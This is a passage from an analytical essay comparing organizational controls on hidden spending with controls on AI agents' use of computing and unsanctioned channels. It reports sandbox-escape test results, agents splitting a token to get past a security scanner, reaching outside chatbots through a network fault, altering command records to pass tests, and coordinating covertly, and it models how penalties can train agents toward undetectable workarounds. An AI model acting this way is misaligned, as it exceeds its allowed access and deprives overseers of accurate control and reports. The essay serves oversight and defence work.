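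AISI's nine runs out of 43 is 21%, while Anthropic's three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 0.002%. Readers can infer very little from this difference about how the models' behaviour compares, because all of AISI's runs had a working connection and many of Anthropic's may not have. To estimate how often an agent will leave its allotted channel, researchers need to know how often it was able to.

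### Anthropic's weakened sandboxes

Tests can supply that missing figure because the researchers create every opportunity themselves. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives Claude models routine work in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something useful outside. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a password, a file or an imitation internet service. The instructions never permit the model to leave. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) explains that a second, secure sandbox surrounds the weak one so that nothing real is at risk.

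Suppose a task requires a database password that the agent doesn't have, and a file outside the sandbox contains one. Siren can record three things:

- The agent *reaches outside* if it gets to the file or tries to.
- It *uses* the outside material if it logs in with the password.
- The use is *misaligned* if no reasonable reading of the instructions would allow it.

These counts differ widely for the same models. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside their allotted channels in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6% to 1.6%. That rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

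Anthropic also reported results from a separate test with more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 used material from outside the sandbox in 39% of them. Newer models did so far less often: Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These figures count only the scenarios in which a model used outside material, so they leave out any in which it looked around outside the sandbox without using what it found.

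Much of the reaching outside depended on the instructions. Some scenarios gave the model wide powers on its own machine, or asked for a thorough search and a list of the places it had looked. Faisal reports that removing such text lowered the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. For the newer models, a fall of that size would eliminate most of the reaching outside. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by six points at most. An agent told to search everywhere resembles the employees who didn't know they were breaking a rule.

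Models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when Anthropic's instructions named the type of sandbox and listed six limits, including that the model should stop and report if it lacked something it needed. Giving models a tool for reporting weaknesses lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. When Anthropic combined both measures with a system that checks commands before they run, models reached outside in no more than 3.7% of scenarios, and misaligned use fell to zero in every model except Mythos 5, where it was 0.1%.

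These comparisons are better evidence of cause than the incidents are, because every model faced the same scenarios and Anthropic changed the instructions deliberately. The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is harder to explain. 杨 reports that Anthropic thinks training examples and practice environments with clear boundaries may have helped, but is not certain.

The number of scenarios also makes the results look more precise than they are. If Anthropic spread the scenarios evenly over the 26 sandboxes, each sandbox appears in about 65 of them, or nearly 4% of the total. One sandbox that a model handles badly could alone account for a misaligned-use rate of 1.6%, and a different set of sandboxes might produce a different rate.

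The percentages don't describe ordinary use either, because Anthropic built the scenarios to be tempting and ran the models without the safeguards in its released products. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is available to everyone but has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. The behaviour has also appeared outside Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. The company rated the incident as low severity.

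### How much could suspicion of a test explain?

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real work. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether later models behaved better because of improved training or because they suspected they were being tested.

In a separate set of audits, Anthropic measured models' suspicion that they were being tested. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appeared to influence a definite choice. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, and Mythos 5.1 in 35%. He objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about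 which way the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

A simple calculation gives an idea of what is at stake. Let a be the share of scenarios in which Mythos 5.2 suspects a test, and suppose that it never uses outside material in those. If r is its rate in the remaining scenarios, then

0.031 = (1 − a) × r, so r = 0.031 ÷ (1 − a)

| Share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Rate of use in the others |
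|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 15.5% |
| 92% | 39% |

If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test as often in the sandbox scenarios as in the audits (43%), it would still be much more restrained than Mythos 5. Suspicion would have to affect about 92% of the sandbox scenarios to explain the entire improvement, assuming Mythos 5 never suspected anything. But the audits used different scenarios, and a task with a password just outside a broken sandbox may be easier to recognise as a test. A rate above 90% can't be ruled out without measuring suspicion in the sandbox scenarios themselves.

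Suspicion of being tested might also make a model more likely to leave its sandbox, since it may see less reason to stay there if it thinks nothing around it is real. In the four incidents with the accidental internet connection, Claude read in its instructions that it was in a simulation and went on to break into real systems. If suspicion has this effect, the test would overstate how often the model leaves its sandbox in real work. Researchers could check by varying how realistic the same scenarios look and seeing whether the rate changes.

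### Whether a price would move the use

None of these incidents and tests directly measures whether agents switch to other resources when one becomes more expensive. The ROME and OpenAI incidents had no comparison group, and Siren varied the agents' instructions and tools but not the price of their computing. A direct test would have to put a cost penalty on one resource and also measure how much agents used its substitutes.

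Suppose a developer trains an agent to answer questions for up to 10 points and deducts one point for every 1,000 words of reasoning it writes. The agent can also pass a question to a second model, whose words the developer does not count. The numbers are invented:

| Method | Agent's words | Second model's words | Total | Task score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason at length | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 9.0 |
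| Reason briefly | 600 | 0 | 600 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| Use the second model | 200 | 900 | 1,100 | 10 | 9.8 |

The developer hopes the agent will switch from long to brief reasoning, which would save 400 words, but the third method earns the highest reward. It cuts the metered count by 800 words and adds 900 elsewhere, so the offset is 900 ÷ 800, or about 113%. A developer who counted only the agent's own words would think the penalty had worked twice as well as hoped, even though total use had risen by a tenth.

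Researchers could separate the two effects by testing four groups of agents, with or without the penalty and with or without access to the second model. They would count both models' words in every group, but the penalty would apply only to the agent's words. If the penalty reduced the total only in the groups without a second model, displacement would be the likely reason. A study that reported only a fall in the agent's own words and equally good answers could not distinguish the second row of the table from the third.

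An agent in training might never find the third method. The laboratory's manager can work out in advance that a private account is cheaper, but reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the agent has tried. If the agent never tries the second model, its metered and total use will fall together. However, ROME tried mining and outside connections that no task required, which is a reason not to assume that an agent will miss the third method.

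An agent could also earn a higher reward by falsifying the measured figure. If it could alter the word count, it could reason at length and keep all 10 points. OpenAI's agents altered records of their commands, but to pass a test rather than to avoid a penalty. Their method could mislead a developer who estimates processor use from the commands in a transcript, but probably not one who measures it directly from outside the sandbox.

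## Which organizational controls have a counterpart for AI agents

A developer who borrows controls from auditors and treasuries relies on a short argument:

1. Charging for some channels, or watching them, can move use to others.
2. AI agents face charges on some channels and can reach others.
3. Therefore, a fall in an agent's metered use does not by itself show that its total use has fallen.

Philippine importers and Ecuadorian companies provide direct evidence for the first premise, but that evidence is about people avoiding taxes, not AI agents. The closest evidence about agents involves blocks rather than prices. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked one attempt because it contained an access token, which works like a password.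 The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, and it wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A price might not have this effect, because an agent can pay it instead of having to find another route or give up.

Agents can reach channels that nobody charges for. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute. The agents didn't have to escape a sandbox, because they could already do more than they were authorised to do.

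An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 is closer to the earlier example of an agent passing questions to an unmetered second model. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a fault in the settings of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. OpenAI's meters would not have counted the chatbot's computing, but the article mentions no charge that the agent could have been avoiding.

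Charging for resources has a less clear counterpart for AI agents, because model providers bill the customer rather than the agent. Like a fine on a bank, the bill changes the behaviour of those who incurred it only if someone passes it on to them. A developer can do this by including the cost in the agent's training reward, stating a budget in its instructions or stopping it when it reaches a spending limit.

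The conclusion still holds, because it requires only that agents could move their use to other channels, not that they have. It doesn't show that a penalty has failed, since the agent may really be using less. A developer has to check those channels to find out.

Five organizational controls have a fairly clear counterpart:

| Control | Counterpart for agents | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | Comparing the agent's reported use with bills and network logs | Records that the agent can't alter |
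| Closing a pool | Removing leftover credentials, caches and storage | Knowledge of which job each belongs to |
| Single treasury account | One gateway for all spending and computing | No route around the gateway |
| Approved alternative | A quick way to request more resources | Requests that pay better than workarounds |
| Informants | Staff or other agents that report hidden use | Informants who don't share the benefit |

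Personal punishment has no close counterpart for AI agents. A Siemens manager stopped approving payments because he feared prison, and California's fund certificates carry a senior official's signature attesting to a figure. An agent has no career or family to protect, so the signature would have to come from the person who deployed it.

### Tracing 25 hours

Suppose the water company's laboratory has an agent that analyses samples on rented processors. At the end of the month, the agent's own meter shows 40 processor-hours, but the provider's bill shows 65. A finance clerk asks the provider for its job records, which list the length of each job and the key that started it, and traces the difference:

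| Reason for the difference | Hours | Used by the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider billed 24 jobs of 45 minutes as full hours | 6 | No |
| Programs kept running after the agent closed its task | 9 | Yes |
| The agent started jobs with a key left over from an old project | 7 | Yes |
| An analyst ran her own job on the same account | 3 | No |

The agent therefore used 56 hours (40 + 9 + 7) of the provider's processor time. Its meter understated this use by 16 hours, and the bill overstated it by 9 hours.

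The bill covers only one provider. The log of the laboratory's own workstation shows that the agent also ran programs there for 4 hours, which brings the total to 60 hours. Even if the meter and the bill had agreed, neither would have included those 4 hours.

Suppose the company had started deducting points for metered hours at the beginning of the month. In the previous month, the meter showed 58 hours and the same tracing found 62. Metered use has fallen by 18 hours but true use by only 2, so about 89% of the apparent saving did not happen. The clerk still can't say that the penalty caused this. The samples may have been harder, and the agent may have used the old key because it found that key first.

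This method works only if the agent can't change the records. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that developers should treat an agent's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted, and protect the systems that record them, which are critical to security. He notes that agents in recent incidents left a good deal of evidence in logs and written reasoning. That is encouraging, but an incident that left no evidence would probably have gone undetected.

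It also helps if a different team keeps one of the records. The sandbox system in *Let It Flow* has central logs, resource limits and separate network rules for each sandbox, but the first warning of ROME's mining came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall.

When a resource is free, there may be no bill to compare with metered usage. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole one of its keys to publicly available AI models in March and used it for three weeks. They consumed about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR received no bill and had no way to set a spending limit on the key. Its staff were used to running huge tests and seeing spurious errors, and its usage dashboard did not show everyone the requests that had hit a rate limit.

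Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a paying customer, a small Mexican company that usually spent about $180 a month on AI services. It received a bill for $82,314 after someone used its stolen key for roughly two days. That is about $41,000 a day, not very different from the roughly $29,000 a day at METR, but only the usage at METR could be mistaken for normal use.

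Both thieves were people or worked for people, but an AI agent that found a key to free credits would be just as hard to notice. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, monitoring for unusual use of keys, and more logging. A developer should therefore assign free resources a notional price and send someone a bill for their use.

### Old keys and a single gateway

The seven hours on the old key resemble spending from an M account because in both cases permission to spend outlasted its purpose. An agent may find such permission easily. In a test of new safeguards, an OpenAI model noticed that a computer it expected to use was missing and began logging in to the same employee's other computers. It also tried and failed to get into her colleagues' computers. The safeguards missed this, though OpenAI judged it low in severity.

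Expiry dates are more reliable than occasional clean-ups because they take effect without anyone having to remember. After its key was stolen, METR shortened the life of its credentials and shut down old systems it no longer needed. But a company that deletes everything old will stop some legitimate jobs, much as Congress cancelled some debts the government still owed. It may also destroy evidence. The clerk could trace the seven hours only because the provider had recorded which key started each job, so a company should copy the logs before it clears old storage.

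A gateway is a service that every request for computing or money must pass through. It identifies the agent, checks how much of its budget remains, and records the use. In the example, it would have refused the old key and counted the agent's background programs.

An agent is hard to identify when it uses someone's account, because a log that records only the account can't separate the agent's work from the user's. That is how the analyst's three hours ended up on the same bill. Agents need their own credentials, preferably new ones for each job, just as Nigerian agencies have their own sub-accounts within the single treasury account.

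The closest thing to such a gateway that a developer has described is OpenAI's *Control Room*. It connects every job in the company's research systems that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. A monitoring system detects a problem and sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
2. The job asks a model for its next output.
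3. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not.

Output can take up to 35 seconds to stop after the order, because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking each one afresh. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests that depend on it. The check takes place where the model runs, so researchers don't have to build a stop button into each program.

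OpenAI built the system to stop jobs rather than charge for them, although the same checkpoint could enforce a budget. The system controls only what a model produces, so refusing further output would not by itself end a program that an agent had already started, such as ROME's mining software.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the other measures around this system. During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models on a cluster that is entirely cut off from the internet, and keeps each model inside a sandbox and a virtual machine (a simulated computer that isolates the model's work from the real computer). It relies on containment because it does not think it can yet rely on training alone to prevent harm.

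Staff then use the model for real work, with access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI depends more at this stage on the model's own behaviour, on software that blocks dangerous requests, and on monitoring. After public release, it also investigates suspicious accounts. A single gateway therefore fits research best and becomes harder to maintain as people give the model more useful things to do.

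A gateway also fails if agents can bypass it. Canale and Soulis list several routes to an AI model: the provider, a cloud company, a reseller that offers hundreds of models, a relay with an unrelated name, or a model stored on the laptop. Most agents can switch between them by changing one setting. The company must therefore block the other routes, not just recommend the official one.

Controls that block an agent's actions still need testing. OpenAI reports in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found ways to escape virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming training, but finding these weaknesses doesn't show how many remain.

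OpenAI's safety monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing the monitoring covers. Needing this much extra computing makes it tempting to monitor only models that seem dangerous. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Microsoft's largest unsupported reserves had likewise built up in accounts that it exempted from reconciliation.

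### Requests and reports

Agents, like employees, may have less reason to work around a limit if they can ask for it to be raised. Anthropic's models left their sandboxes less often when they had a tool for reporting weaknesses. This gives the idea some support, although reporting a weakness isn't the same as requesting more computing power.

In training, asking also has to earn enough. Suppose a finished task earns 10 points and the developer grants half of all requests for more processor time. If a refusal leaves the agent with nothing, asking earns an average of 5 points, while a workaround that succeeds 80% of the time earns 8. The developer could award 7 points for stopping properly after a refusal:

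(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 7) = 8.5

The agent now earns more by asking than by using the workaround. But it also earns more by asking than by honestly attempting any task it would finish less than 85% of the time, so it may learn to request processor time it doesn't need, the equivalent of padding a budget. Someone therefore has to check quickly whether requests are justified.

OpenAI generally requires staff who use its coding tool, Codex, to turn on Auto-Review, which evaluates potentially risky actions and hands them back to the user. This gives the agent an alternative to a flat refusal. But an employee who receives dozens of these requests a day may approve them without reading them, as some Siemens managers did with payment forms.

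Informants are a weaker control, because a developer can't assume that agents will report one another. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through an unsanctioned message board. Agents may share this reluctance with people. Lin Zhe observed that people in China usually reported a small coffer only when they had been denied a share of it. An agent assigned to report others should therefore have its own task and reward, and gain nothing from the other agents' tasks or rewards.

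Any OpenAI employee may also propose that the company disclose an incident. If colleagues disagree, an internal safety group decides. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. The rules for these assessments cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

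These assessors resemble external auditors and share some of their weaknesses. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment of four AI developers, that any participant could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor very relevant, and said that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its judgement. Assessors may also depend on developers for access, as with the free credits that the thieves used.

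The companies decide most of this for themselves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. Its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, companies that run models, and their customers to secure the systems they control.

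### Penalties that teach concealment

Becker's offender compares the gain with the likely punishment before acting. An agent in training doesn't need that foresight, because training reinforces whatever scored well. A penalty for hidden use may therefore teach the agent to use methods the developer can't detect.

In the earlier example, brief reasoning earned an agent 9.3 points, while passing the work to an unmetered model earned 9.8. Suppose the developer subtracts 5 points whenever it detects the second model:

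| Method | Chance of detection | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Brief reasoning on the meter | Not applicable | 9.3 |
| Second model over the network | 50% | 9.8 − 2.5 = 7.3 |
| Second model on the same machine | 2% | 9.8 − 0.1 = 9.7 |

If the agent tries all three, training will favour the third. The developer will then detect 2% of hidden use instead of 50%, which will look like success even if the agent uses a second model as often as before.

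Like AI agents, people move to methods that are harder to detect, but the two respond differently to threats. Bavarian church members paid more after receiving a letter about audits, before any audit took place. A penalty that never occurs in training does not change an agent's reward, though the agent may still respond to a warning in its instructions. Becker's idea of saving money on enforcement by combining rare detection with severe punishment is especially unreliable for training agents. A 1% chance of losing 250 points has the same average penalty as a 50% chance of losing 5, but at the 1% rate, an agent that tried the method 100 times would have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never being caught.

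This is a good reason to close a channel rather than punish its use. If the developer can't close it, it should base the penalty on total use, measured from outside the sandbox, so that a hidden hour is penalized as much as a metered one. It can also keep some detection methods out of training and use them only to check the trained agent. That would reveal an agent that has learned to avoid the other methods, as long as the developer doesn't keep adjusting the training until the agent passes this check too.

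OpenAI tests how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before release. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Penalizing a model for such statements might teach it to stop writing them but keep cheating.

### Agents with nothing to save for

The parks department kept its surplus for bad years, and Dell's finance staff put money away for the next quarter. An agent that stops existing when its task ends has no future period to save for, so it may have no motive to build a reserve.

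This is a fair objection to the prediction that agents will hoard, but displacement doesn't require hoarding. The laboratory's agent used the old key during a single month's work. Agents can also leave things for one another. The messages and files on OpenAI's message board were useful to later agents, even if the agents that wrote them got nothing back. A company that gives its agents lasting memory or shared storage makes a reserve more useful to them.

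METR's risk report examined a stronger version of this question, whether agents inside AI companies could run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small operations of this kind, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. This is a cautious judgement about what agents might attempt, not a measurement of their tendency to accumulate computing resources.

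### Useful work outside the channel

Some off-channel use is harmless, and some is valuable. OpenAI's persistent model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post the result only to the company's Slack, but the contest's rules called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its method publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by an Anthropic model.

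The submission helped the contest, but OpenAI itself could have published the method if someone had asked. In its hour of searching, the model also exposed a weakness that another agent could have used for something worse. A useful result can be worth keeping even when the company closes the route that produced it, just as a hidden spreadsheet can be kept as business-managed IT.

For the same reason, the clerk who finds 16 unmetered hours should ask what they were for before anyone deducts points. The old key should expire in any case, but if the nine hours of background programs were necessary, the company should also fix the meter and raise the agent's budget.
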